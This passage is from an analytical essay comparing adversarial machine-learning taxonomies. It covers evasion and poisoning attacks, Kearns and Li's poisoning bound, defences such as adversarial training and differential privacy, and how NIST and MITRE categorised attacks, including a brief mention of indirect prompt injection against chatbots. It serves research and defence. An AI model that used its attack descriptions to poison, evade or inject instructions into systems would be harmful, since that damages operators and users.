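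Biggio and Roli argue that minimally perturbed examples can only support guarantees against an average level of perturbation. That is true if the tester reports the average, but the table above comes entirely from minimal distances. A message evades the filter at a given budget whenever its minimum distance is within that budget, so a tester who knows the exact minimum for every message can work out the whole curve. This works only when the attacker knows the filter. If the attacker uses a surrogate, the tester has to carry out the attack at each budget, because a message that crosses the surrogate's boundary may not cross the real one.

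In tests on the iCub robot's vision system, which had to recognise 28 objects, one of the classifiers rejected inputs that were too far from its training data. It made some additional errors when nobody attacked it. It resisted small perturbations, but the curve showed that it lost this advantage as they grew. A test at a single small budget would have made the rejection mechanism look more effective than it was.

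Such a curve shows only what the tested attack achieved, so Biggio and Roli go too far when they present it as assurance that performance won't fall by more than a certain amount if the perturbation stays below a certain size. A gradient-based search can get stuck at a change that is not the best available, and a better attack would then produce a lower curve.

### A mismatch between two distributions

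Papernot and colleagues begin from PAC learning, a theory of when a learner can generalise from examples. The letters stand for "probably approximately correct". In this theory, nature draws every example from a fixed but unknown distribution $D$ over inputs and labels. The risk of a classifier $h$ is its expected loss,

$$r(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\,[\ell_h(x,y)]$$

If $h^*$ is the classifier with the lowest risk in some family $\mathcal{H}$, and $\hat h$ is the one the learner picks after seeing the training data, then with enough data

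$$P\bigl(|r(h^*) - r(\hat h)| \le \varepsilon\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The learner is therefore probably (with probability at least $1-\delta$) within $\varepsilon$ of the best it could have done. This holds only if the data in deployment also come from $D$, the stationarity assumption that Barreno and colleagues had discussed in 2006. On this view, an attacker changes the distribution of either the training data, as in poisoning, or the data the trained filter classifies, as in a good-word attack.

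The guarantee also covers only the average loss, so high test accuracy gives little protection against an attacker. Suppose one input in a thousand falls in some unusual region, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. Its accuracy can still be 99.9%, but an attacker who sends only inputs from that region succeeds every time.

However, the definition is very broad. Snow on a traffic sign also changes the distribution, so a mismatch alone doesn't distinguish an attack from bad weather. The definition also doesn't help identify model theft, because an attacker can copy a model by sending it ordinary inputs.

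| | Yuan and colleagues | Biggio and Roli | Papernot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker chooses | One altered input | A set of altered samples | A distribution of data |
| What the attacker optimises | The size of the change | Any stated objective | Not specified |
| Limits on the attacker | Valid pixel values | Any set of permitted changes | None |
| Evasion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
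| Poisoning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Theft of models or data | No | In principle | No |

### The limit on poisoning

The distribution view fits Michael Kearns and Ming Li's 1993 theorem, which bounds the share $\beta$ of the training data that an attacker can control while a learner can still guarantee an error rate of $\varepsilon$.

An example shows where the limit of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ comes from. Suppose a tenth of all mail comes from one sender, and other mail gives no clue to whether that sender's messages are spam. The attacker replaces 100 randomly chosen messages out of 1,100 in the training set. Among the remaining 1,000, about 100 come from this sender and have the correct label. The attacker makes all 100 replacements look like that sender's mail and gives them the opposite label. The learner has about 100 examples with each label and can only guess. If it guesses wrong,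 it misclassifies a tenth of all mail.

The attacker needed 100 of the 1,100 messages, or 9.1%. In general, the two labels balance when the attacker's share equals the honest share of the disputed messages:

$$\beta = (1-\beta)\,\varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The limit applies to the worst case, in which the attacker concentrates on the examples the learner cannot check. It therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that random flips degraded a support vector machine only when they reached about 40% of the labels, a much higher share.

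### The "no free lunch" theorem

Papernot and colleagues wanted a comparable result for attacks on finished models, where no share of corrupted data is available to measure the attack. In the 2016 version of their paper, they define an attack as $\alpha$-effective against a family $\mathcal{H}$ and a distribution $D$ if the attacker's distribution $D'$ satisfies

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}_{D'}[\ell_h] = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}_{D}[\ell_h] + \alpha$$

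The best classifier on ordinary, or benign, data has loss $L$. Even a defender who knew $D'$ and chose the best classifier for it would have loss $L + \alpha$. If an attacker is present with probability $q$, the theorem implies that every classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ has an expected loss of at least $L + q\alpha$.

The proof averages the two situations. A classifier loses at least $L + \alpha$ when the attacker is present and at least $L$ otherwise, so

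$$q\,\mathbb{E}_{D'}[\ell_h] + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[\ell_h] \;\ge\; q(L+\alpha) + (1-q)L \;=\; L + q\alpha$$

If the benign loss is 0.05, an attacker is present one time in five, and $\alpha = 0.3$, the bound is $0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.11$. Choosing at random among several classifiers doesn't help, because the expected loss of the mixture is an average of losses that all satisfy the same bound.

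The theorem follows almost entirely from the definition, which already requires every classifier in the family to do badly against the attack. Papernot and colleagues considered a weaker definition, under which the attack only has to hurt the classifier that the defender has deployed. They set it aside because a defender can weaken such attacks by collecting more data or training on adversarial examples, remedies that are assumed not to work under the stronger definition.

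It also leaves open whether such attacks exist. Papernot and colleagues make their case with a drawing in which a straight line separates most of the data well, but the true boundary curves strongly in one sparsely populated corner. If an attacker sends only inputs from that corner, no straight line classifies them well. This is plausible for linear classifiers, but the drawing doesn't show how an attacker would produce such inputs or how much effort that would take. Papernot and colleagues leave that question to future research.

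Without a limit on $D'$, the definition admits attacks that nobody could carry out. The attacker could choose a distribution in which a coin toss decides the label of every input. Any classifier would then be wrong half the time, which gives $\alpha = 0.45$ in the example. Biggio and Roli's set of permitted changes, $\Phi$, excludes this distribution if the application doesn't allow it. But a realistic attack can come close to it because, as Biggio and Roli note, no learning algorithm can separate malicious samples from legitimate ones once their features are indistinguishable.

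Papernot and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish a conflict between accuracy and robustness, although Yuan and colleagues summarise it as a trade-off between the two. Papernot and colleagues point out that nobody can fool a classifier that is right on every input, and call the dichotomy "a false one". In their list of contributions they describe the theorem as concerning learning "from limited data", but in the section that contains it they assume enough data to make sampling error negligible. They argue for a tension between accuracy and robustness separately and informally, on the grounds that robustness requires more complex classifiers, which overfit when data are scarce.

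### Richer families of classifiers

A second theorem is supposed to show that complexity helps. It compares $\mathcal{H}$ with a larger family $\mathcal{H}'$, which Papernot and colleagues call $\beta$-rich. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with Kearns and Li's.) For every distribution $D$, the best classifier $h'$ in the larger family has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}[\ell_{h'}] \le \min\{\,l_D,\; \mathbb{E}_{D}[\ell_{h^*}] - \beta\,\}$$

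where $h^*$ is the best classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ and $l_D$ is the lowest loss that any function at all can achieve on $D$.

The minimum looks like a mistake. Suppose the lowest possible loss is $l_D = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.03$. If the smaller family achieves a loss of 0.05, the larger one must reach 0.01, even though 0.02 would already be an improvement of 0.03. If the smaller family achieves 0.02, the larger one would need a loss of $-0.01$, which is impossible. Because the condition must hold for every distribution, including those on which the smaller family already achieves the lowest possible loss, no family can meet it with a positive $\beta$.

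The condition makes sense with a maximum, because the richer family then has to reach 0.02 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so it either improves by $\beta$ or does as well as possible. The theorem also assumes that $l_D$ is far below $\mathbb{E}_{D}[\ell_{h^*}] - \beta$. Under a maximum, this assumption guarantees exactly the improvement of $\beta$ that the proof uses, so Papernot and colleagues very probably intended a maximum.

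They conclude that the richer family contains a classifier with an expected loss below $L + q\alpha - \beta$, or 0.08 in the example with $\beta = 0.03$. But even with the maximum, the proof has a gap. It assumes that the classifier that does best against the attack also improves by $\beta$ on ordinary data. The definition guarantees that improvement only for the classifier that does best on ordinary data, which may be a different one.

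The result also applies only to an attacker who prepared for the simpler family. Papernot and colleagues concede that the defender gains nothing from $\mathcal{H}'$ if the attack works against $\mathcal{H}'$ too.

### What the published version dropped

Papernot and colleagues removed the "no free lunch" theorem from the published 2018 version and don't explain why. The 2016 preprint ends its abstract with the tension between complexity, accuracy and resilience, and its conclusion claims a formal proof of a tension between security and precision. The published paper doesn't mention the theorem in its abstract, list of contributions, body or conclusion. Readers who follow Yuan and colleagues' reference to the theorem will find it only in the preprint.

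Papernot and colleagues also drop the introduction to PAC learning but keep parts of the distribution view. They still describe poisoning as altering "the distribution $D$ that generated the training data", but no longer explain what $D$ is. They keep Kearns and Li's limit and the remark that robust models need complexity, which makes them hard to defend. They now say this "may indicate a fundamental disadvantage for the defender". In the abstract, they describe building a theory of how sensitive learning algorithms are to their data, modeled on PAC learning, as a task for researchers.

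### The defender's move

The published version also lacks a passage on Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. Papernot and colleagues had used such a game in 2016 to describe evasion, generalising a model by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. The defender publishes a classifier $h$. The attacker then chooses a rule $\Delta$ for altering inputs, at a cost $c(x, \Delta(x))$. On a sample of $n$ inputs, the defender solves

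$$\min_h \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_h(\Delta(x_i), y_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta \in \arg\min_{\Delta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[\ell^a_h(\Delta(x_i), y_i) + c(x_i, \Delta(x_i))\bigr]$$

where $\ell^a_h$ is the attacker's own loss. This resembles Biggio and Roli's nested formula for poisoning with the order reversed. There the attacker moves first and the victim trains without suspecting anything, while here the defender anticipates the attack.

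The game can represent deterrence. In the earlier example, a message scores 10 and needs a change of length 2. If each unit of change reduces the spammer's payoff by 1 and delivery adds 2.5, the spammer gains 0.5. If the defender adds 5 to every score, the message needs a change of length 3 and the spammer would lose 0.5, so the spammer gives up. However, the filter now also blocks legitimate messages that used to score between $-5$ and 0. Under Yuan and colleagues' definition, the adversarial example still exists but is farther away, and the formula doesn't account for whether anyone would bother to make it.

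Cost was part of the subject from the start, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between spammer and filter. Yuan and colleagues mention that game but leave the defender out of their own definition. The published SoK still comes closest to such a game when it describes training as a contest in which the attacker perturbs each example to maximise the loss and the learner tries to minimise it. A budget limits the attacker's perturbations, but using it carries no cost. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Murat Kantarcioglu kept game theory central in their book *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published the same year as the SoK.

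The Stackelberg game is NP-hard to solve in general, and Biggio and Roli say that generating enough attack samples may take too much computation for large datasets with many features. They discuss games only as a way to design defences, and observe that the proofs of a unique equilibrium assume that each player knows everything about the other. Real attackers follow no agreed rules and may not want what the model assumes, so Biggio and Roli suggest checking the assumed objectives against observed attacks. Their own definition of an attack needs the same check, because a real spammer may not be trying to maximise a classifier's confidence.

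## How the surveys sorted defences

The surveys sort attacks mainly by when they happen, what the attacker wants and what the attacker knows, but they sort defences on other principles. Papernot and colleagues group defences by the property a model should have, Biggio and Roli by whether the designer is responding to an attack or anticipating one, and Akhtar and Mian by which part of the system the defender changes. Yuan and colleagues use two of Biggio and Roli's terms with different meanings. A reader who has found the class of an attack therefore can't look up a matching class of defence.

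### Robust, private, fair and accountable models

Papernot and colleagues sort defences under three headings. The first is robustness to distribution drift, a mismatch that they say both poisoning and evasion create. The second is privacy, and the third is fairness and accountability.

Most of the poisoning defences the surveys describe assume that poisoned examples look unusual. Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues remove outliers before training. Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues keep the outliers but measure the spread of the data in a way that a few extreme points can't distort much. The assumption fits the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which used enormous messages, better than an attack whose examples are made to look ordinary. As defences against evasion, the surveys discuss gradient masking, which they describe as easy to get around, and adversarial training.

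The privacy heading brings in differential privacy, which had developed separately from research on evasion and poisoning. A randomised algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $T$ and $T'$ that differ in at most one record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(T) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(T') \in S] + \delta$$

Here the output is usually a trained model. A small $\varepsilon$ means that one person's record can hardly change the output, and $\delta$ allows for a small chance that the bound fails.

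One method that Papernot and colleagues describe is randomised response. Suppose a company asks its users a sensitive yes-or-no question, and each user tells the truth with probability 1/2 and otherwise picks an answer at random. Someone whose true answer is "yes" then says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$ and $\delta = 0$. An observer who thought the two answers equally likely can never become more than 75% sure of one user's true answer. But the company can still estimate how many users would truthfully answer "yes". If 40% say "yes", the true share is about 30%, because $0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.4$.

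Other methods add the noise later. Martín Abadi and colleagues add it to the gradients that update a network's parameters during training. Another approach splits the private data among several "teacher" models, which vote on the labels of public examples. The developer adds noise to the votes, trains a "student" model on the results and releases only the student. Developers can also add noise to a finished model's predictions, but the amount needed grows with the number of queries. For neural networks, researchers had only loose bounds on how much one training example can affect the model, so they had to add a lot of noise, which often made the models less useful.

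Differential privacy defends directly against membership inference because it limits what anyone can learn about whether a record was in the training set. It doesn't stop anyone from copying the model, and the chapter on defences by Papernot and colleagues includes no defence against this kind of attack, known as model extraction. The chapter also has no separate heading for availability.

Fairness and accountability have the opposite problem, since no class of attack corresponds to them. A dishonest data collector might manipulate a model so that it discriminates against some group, but historical data can also make a model discriminate without any attacker. Accountability, which here means explaining a model's predictions, can even help an attacker. Researchers had already used influence functions, which trace a prediction to the training examples behind it, to design poisoning attacks.

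The grouping brings out some real connections. Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey trained a model against an adversary that tried to guess a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, from the model's output. They used the method both to make predictions fairer and to remove sensitive annotations from images, which is a privacy task.

### Reactive and proactive

Biggio and Roli describe security as an arms race and illustrate it with image spam. Around 2005, spammers began putting their messages in attached images, where text filters couldn't detect them. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then obscured the text with random noise, much like the text in a CAPTCHA, and defenders trained classifiers on the images' visual features.

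Attackers and defenders were each responding to what the other had already done. Biggio and Roli call a defence reactive if it counters past attacks. Reactive defences include detecting new attacks early, retraining often, and having experts check the classifier's decisions. A proactive defence aims to prevent future attacks. The designer identifies likely threats, simulates them, adds countermeasures where necessary, and repeats the process before releasing the system. Biggio and Roli favour this approach but concede that reacting is sometimes more convenient and effective.

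"Wild Patterns" (2018) divides proactive defences into two groups. Security by design means building a classifier that should resist attack even if the attacker knows everything about it. This group includes robust learning algorithms and the rejection of inputs far from the training data. Security by obscurity means hiding information from an attacker who has to probe the system, for example by randomising the classifier's answers. The survey therefore uses the attacker's knowledge to classify defences as well as attacks.

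Yuan and colleagues use the same two words to divide defences for deep networks, but the dividing line is different. Their reactive defences detect adversarial examples after someone has built the network, and their proactive defences make the network more robust before attackers generate adversarial examples. They list three kinds of each:

- **Reactive:** detecting adversarial inputs, reconstructing clean inputs from altered ones, and verifying a network's properties
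- **Proactive:** distillation (training a network on another network's class probabilities), adversarial training, and designing more robust classifiers

The difference matters for MagNet, a system by Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen that rejects images unlike its training data and repairs those that are only slightly off. Yuan and colleagues count it as reactive because it works on inputs to a finished network. Biggio and Roli count it as proactive because the designer installs it before any attack has happened. (They cite it under both design and obscurity, since it also involves randomisation.)

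Verification fits the label "reactive" even less well, because it does not depend on an attack having occurred. Guy Katz and colleagues' program Reluplex can prove that no adversarial example exists within a small distance of a given input, although it is slow and handles only networks of a few hundred nodes. Conversely, retraining a spam filter on last week's spam is Biggio and Roli's standard reactive defence, but it has no obvious place in Yuan and colleagues' list, which includes retraining only as a proactive measure. Biggio and Roli's definition is more useful to someone running a service, because it separates work that must continue after release from work that can be finished beforehand.

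### What the defender changes

Akhtar and Mian sort defences by the part of the system that changes:

| What changes | Complete defence | Detection only |
|---|---|---|
| Training or input | Adversarial training, image compression, random resizing (no split) | – |
| The network | Penalties on the gradient, distillation, added layers | A detector attached to the network's internal layers |
| Nothing in the network; the defender adds an external model | A component that repairs the image before classification | Feature squeezing, MagNet |

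A complete defence tries to classify an adversarial example correctly, while a detector only flags it. Feature squeezing, by Weilin Xu and colleagues, is a detector. It simplifies an image by reducing the number of colours and smoothing the result, then compares the network's predictions for the original and simplified versions. A large difference suggests that someone has tampered with the image.

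This scheme is practical for a developer, who may be able to filter inputs but not retrain a network that another company supplied. The boundaries between its categories are less reliable. Akhtar and Mian say that an add-on leaves the original model intact, but one method they list as an add-on trains the classifier together with a second network that tries to fool it. They also list MagNet as detection only, although it repairs some images and passes them to the classifier.

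Biggio and Roli give a reason the choice of component matters. In tests on the iCub robot, strongly altered images became indistinguishable from another class by the time they reached the network's later layers. Replacing the final classifier can't help then, so they argue that the defender must retrain or redesign the deeper layers.

### What happened to the 2006 proposals

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues suggested several defences. Regularisation penalises overly complex models during training, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. A held-out set of test data can reveal that someone has poisoned the model. Disinformation misleads the attacker about the system, and randomisation makes its behaviour harder to predict.

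| Proposal | Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | Papernot and colleagues, 2018 | Biggio and Roli | Akhtar and Mian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularisation | Listed | Listed | By design | Changes to training or the network |
| Held-out data | A test for poisoning | Rejected as secrecy | No class of its own | Absent |
| Disinformation | Listed, with honeypots as an example | Rejected as secrecy | By obscurity | Absent |
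| Randomisation | Listed with disinformation | Not credited to Barreno and colleagues | By obscurity | Changes to input or the network |

Yuan and colleagues have no class for disinformation or held-out data either. They mention regularisation as an effect of adversarial training and random noise as one way to reconstruct an input.

Regularisation gained the most from later research. Biggio and Roli report a result by Huan Xu and colleagues that, for linear support vector machines, regularised training is equivalent to preparing for the worst bounded noise. The reason is easiest to see for a single input. If the classifier's weights are $w$ and the attacker may add any change $r$ of size up to $c$, the most the score can fall is

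$$\max_{\lVert r \rVert_p \le c} (-w \cdot r) = c\,\lVert w \rVert_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

If a filter has weights (3, 4), changing the input by a straight-line distance of 1 lowers the score by at most 5, while changing each feature by up to 1 can lower it by as much as 7. Penalising large weights therefore limits the damage, and the right way to measure their size depends on the kind of change the defender expects.

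Papernot and colleagues reported the other proposals in 2016 without objection. In the published version they reject "obfuscation or disinformation", in which the defender keeps held-out data or model details secret. They say it violates security fundamentals such as those of Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century writer on military cryptography. Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key needs to be secret, and the users can change it.

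The objection is sound for a model's design, which is hard to replace once an attacker discovers it. It is less convincing for held-out data, because a defender can draw a new test set whenever the old one leaks, much as they would replace a leaked key. It is also less convincing for randomisation, because an attacker can know the procedure without knowing the next random number. Differential privacy, which Papernot and colleagues recommend, also relies on unpredictable noise.

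Biggio and Roli keep obscurity as a class of defence and judge its methods by how well they work. They count gradient masking as a failure and leave open how much randomised answers hinder the training of a surrogate model. They also move honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable services that attract attackers, to the reactive group because defenders use them to collect new spam and malware.

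### The Marauder's Map

In November 2018 Nicolas Papernot, the SoK's first author, started instead from general rules for secure systems. His paper *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* examines learning systems using design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. One of these, open design, is that a system's protection should not depend on keeping its design secret from attackers, which is close to Kerckhoffs's rule.

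Another principle is fail-safe defaults, which means a system refuses access unless it has a reason to grant it. An ordinary classifier instead returns an answer for any input, including random noise. Papernot connects this principle with verification and with admission control, which means deciding whether to let an input into the system or act on an output. He also calls for reliable records of compromise, so that defenders can learn how often attackers exploit these weaknesses. His third direction is formal theory that would align security and privacy with a model's ability to generalise.

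The principles give a reason for some defences that the surveys only listed. A detector and a verification program look unrelated in Akhtar and Mian's scheme, but both can help a system decide when not to trust an answer. The surveys also largely omit record-keeping, apart from Biggio and Roli's reactive defences. The principles describe what a secure system should do, but a developer can't use them to tell whether a particular detector works.

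### One defence in every scheme

Adversarial training means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the model to give them their correct labels. Papernot and colleagues write one version, by Ruitong Huang and colleagues, as

$$\min_{h} \sum_i \max_{\lVert r_i \rVert \le c} \ell\bigl(h(x_i + r_i), y_i\bigr)$$

The attacker picks each change $r_i$, no larger than $c$, to raise the loss, and the learner adjusts the model $h$ to lower it.

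| Source | Where adversarial training belongs |
|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Robustness to distribution drift, against larger perturbations at inference |
| Biggio and Roli | Proactive, by design, against evasion |
| Yuan and colleagues | Proactive |
| Akhtar and Mian | Changes to training, but Aleksander Madry and colleagues' version under changes to the network |
| Papernot's *Marauder's Map* | No single principle, though it is compatible with open design |

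Akhtar and Mian place adversarial training in two categories because it can be described in two ways. It is a change to the training if the adversarial examples are treated as extra data, and a change to the network if they are treated as part of the loss function, which Akhtar and Mian count as part of the network. Biggio and Roli also distinguish two versions of adversarial training. They call retraining on simulated attacks heuristic and compare it with the 2004 spam filter of Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and they discuss the min–max version under robust optimisation.

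A defence's class doesn't indicate how well it works. In an early experiment on MNIST, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to reduce a digit classifier's error from 89.4% to 17.9% on adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method, the attack they had trained against. Yuan and colleagues report that adversarial training on ImageNet helped against one-step attacks but not iterative ones. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a model with one attack and found that it was no longer robust when they tested it with another.

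Papernot and colleagues concluded in 2016 that defenders must train on examples from all known attacks. By 2018 they thought no such collection could cover every possible input, and that models need to be less certain about inputs far from their training data. Madry and colleagues' results were more encouraging, because training against one strong iterative attack also protected a network against a range of others. Akhtar and Mian report that networks trained this way were 89% accurate under attack on MNIST, where each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 45% accurate on the CIFAR photographs, where each could change by up to 8/255.

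Adversarial training remains in use. In the 2025 edition of its report *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists it among the main mitigations for evasion, but warns that it requires a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean data.

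## Which categories later taxonomies kept

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has twice tried to give researchers and companies a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. In 2019 it published a draft for comment, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues. NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 and replaced it with *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. The edition labelled 2023 came out in January 2024, and another followed in March 2025.

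A category's survival in these documents shows that the people compiling a standard vocabulary found it worth keeping, but not that it fits real attacks. A few researchers have examined deployed systems to see whether the categories fit.

### A draft compiled from the surveys

Elham Tabassi of NIST and four co-authors from MITRE, a research non-profit, reviewed more than a dozen surveys to find the most common themes and terms. Their primary sources were the SoK, *Wild Patterns*, and the surveys by Akhtar and Mian, Chakraborty and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues. They also used the survey by Yuan and colleagues and the Berkeley group's articles. They noted that the surveys often cite the same papers, so a term's popularity among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

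Their glossary gives sources for most of its 104 terms. They cite the SoK for data injection, logic corruption and the trust model; *Wild Patterns* for error specificity and the security evaluation curve; and Akhtar and Mian for universal perturbations and one-step methods. The four degrees of misclassification, from lower confidence to one chosen error on one chosen input, come from Chakraborty and colleagues. The glossary keeps "causative" and "exploratory" as other names for attacks on training and on the finished model.

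Tabassi and colleagues kept some earlier mistakes along with the categories. Like Chakraborty and colleagues, they wrongly describe membership inference as finding out whether a record belongs to the same distribution as the training data. They cite Biggio and Roli for an entry that calls error-specific attacks "targeted", a usage that Biggio and Roli had explicitly rejected. They also cite Biggio and Roli for the claim that an attacker with perfect knowledge has the training data only "in some cases". That wording comes from Akhtar and Mian. In Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns*, such an attacker always has the data.

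The draft's main innovation was to separate an attack's consequences from the attack itself. Tabassi and colleagues argued that consequences also depend on the defences and may not be what the attacker intended. For example, a poisoned spam filter that blocks legitimate mail does much less damage if someone checks the blocked messages every hour. None of the surveys had made this separation, which would have helped them classify a spammer who disables a filter to get advertisements through. But the later NIST report went back to classifying attacks by the attacker's goals.

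In *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, April Galyardt, Nathan VanHoudnos and a colleague objected that the draft summarised academic research, mainly on supervised classification, in the terms academics use. They urged NIST to take a broader view because the taxonomy would influence policy and research.

### The axes in the 2025 edition

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The 2023 edition used the same five dimensions. The 2025 edition cites Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* and a paper by Octavian Suciu and colleagues for earlier classification frameworks. Its reference list omits the SoK, Chakraborty and colleagues' survey, and the Berkeley group's 2006 and 2010 articles. The remaining Berkeley categories therefore probably came through Biggio and Roli, since the report largely follows their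 division into goal, knowledge and capability.

| Axis | 2019 draft | 2025 edition | Closest survey to the 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Training or testing, with separate targets along the data pipeline | Training or deployment | Papernot and colleagues, without the pipeline |
| Aim | Integrity, availability and confidentiality, as consequences | Availability, integrity and privacy, as goals | Biggio and Roli |
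| Capability | Part of the attack technique | Six kinds of access or control | Biggio and Roli, with more detail |
| Knowledge | Black-, grey- and white-box | Black-, grey- and white-box | Biggio and Roli |
| Number of steps | A subdivision of gradient-based evasion | Only in descriptions of attacks | None |
| Norm | Only in the glossary | Only in descriptions of attacks | None |

Attacks can be classified by the attacker's aim. An "availability breakdown" disrupts other users' "timely and reliable access" to the system. An "integrity violation" makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce predictions that suit the attacker. A "privacy compromise" leaks restricted or proprietary information, including the training data and the model's weights or architecture.

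The first definition covers slow answers as well as wrong ones, so it includes attacks that waste a model's energy or time. Vassilev and colleagues also list the 2012 attack on support vector machines under availability, agreeing with Biggio and Roli rather than with Papernot and colleagues.

Their privacy category is less precise than the SoK's. They acknowledge that security specialists would normally speak of confidentiality, but they follow a survey of privacy attacks in using "privacy" for both concepts, so model theft and leaked patient records fall under the same heading.

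The report's index groups attacks by aim and gives each an identification number. Poisoning with correct labels appears under both availability and integrity, because the same technique can serve either aim. Another heading, "supply chain attacks", describes how the attacker gets in, not what the attacker wants. Model poisoning consequently has three numbers, one for each heading under which it appears. (In June 2025 NIST announced that it had found an error on the index's first page and would correct it in a future revision.)

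**Capability.** The six capabilities are control of the training data, model, test data and source code, plus query access and a "label limit". Under a label limit, the attacker can supply training examples but can't choose their labels. Calling a restriction a capability is strange, but the distinction is useful. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes already had this limit in 2008.

This list improves on the SoK's ranking of access to training in two ways. It replaces logic corruption with control of the model or the source code, so an attacker who edits the parameters of a finished network now has a category. It also stops counting reading the training data as an attack. Vassilev and colleagues treat access to the data as knowledge that can make other attacks stronger.

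Query access also distinguishes Lowd and Meek's two spammers, as feedback does in Biggio and colleagues' 2014 model. Query access seems better classified as a capability than as a kind of knowledge, because a defender can limit how many queries a user makes even if the user already knows a great deal about the model.

Later taxonomies kept the attacker's knowledge as a category. A white-box attacker has "full knowledge about the ML system", including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings that the developer chooses before training), and may also know about the defences. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query it. Grey-box attacks lie in between.

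Two of the report's grey-box examples match cases on which the surveys disagreed. In the report, an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights is grey-box, as Biggio and Roli would have said. An attacker who has the model and its weights but not the training data, such as someone who extracts a model from a phone, is also grey-box. But in their chapter on evasion, Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as someone who knows the architecture and parameters, without mentioning training data. By that definition, the attacker who extracts the model from a phone is white-box, as in the SoK.

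Like *Beware the Black-Box*, they divide black-box evasion into attacks that use scores, final labels or a substitute model. They report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is more informative for a defender than the term "black-box". However, they describe Papernot and colleagues' substitute-model attack as using scores, although its main achievement was working from labels alone.

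For generative systems such as chatbots, the 2025 edition adds attacks through direct prompts and indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the system reads. It also adds misuse as a further aim of attacks on these systems.

### What happened to the axes of the deep-learning surveys

The 2025 edition does not classify attacks by the norm of the perturbation or the number of steps. Vassilev and colleagues mention these properties only when describing particular evasion attacks, which is sensible because neither helps much in describing attacks that poison a spam filter or steal a model.

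The report also omits Yuan and colleagues' benchmark axis. It instead discusses the kind of data under attack, such as images, text, audio or network traffic, but states that the taxonomy doesn't depend on it. Universal perturbations have a short section among the white-box evasion attacks.

The report by Vassilev and colleagues supports Biggio and Roli's view that a norm is not enough to describe what an attacker may change. It cites two studies covering malicious network traffic, malicious domains and phishing. Both found that attacks designed for continuous data such as images often produce examples that could not exist in practice, such as a network connection with a byte count that is impossible for its number of packets. Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues therefore defined evasion in terms of changes to the actual object, and used that definition to make working malicious Android apps that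 evaded a detector.

The 2025 edition still uses "targeted" confusingly, in two senses. In targeted evasion, the attacker aims for a class of their choosing, which is how Yuan and colleagues use the term. In targeted poisoning, the attacker aims at a few chosen samples, which is the Berkeley group's meaning.

Some confusion about the history of evasion has also persisted. Vassilev and colleagues accept Biggio and Roli's account that two groups independently developed gradient-based evasion in 2013, and mention the spam filter research of 2004. But they trace evasion back to 1988 work by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, which would count as poisoning under their own definitions.

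### Tactics and accidents

MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public database of attacks on AI. It is modeled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how intruders behave in computer networks, and groups techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's goal at a given step. Tactics include reconnaissance, gaining initial access and exfiltrating data.

In one ATLAS case, described by Vassilev and colleagues, researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection by training a copy of its model and using what they learned to attack the real one. The NIST index classes copying a model as a privacy attack and evading it as an integrity attack. ATLAS can record them as successive steps in one operation, which is more helpful to a security team that notices the queries used for copying and wants to know what may come next. The surveys' categories are better for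 comparing two evasion algorithms, because ATLAS would put both under the same tactic.

Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, instead divides failures by whether anyone intended them. The intentional failures include poisoning, model theft and membership inference, and the unintentional ones include inadequate testing and changes in the environment that the model can't handle. Both NIST taxonomies exclude unintentional failures. Microsoft's scheme is therefore more useful to an engineer who has just seen a car miss a stop sign and may not yet know whether an attacker or snow caused it. It is less useful for choosing which attacker to simulate, because it doesn't classify attacks by what the attacker knows.

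### How well the categories fit deployed systems

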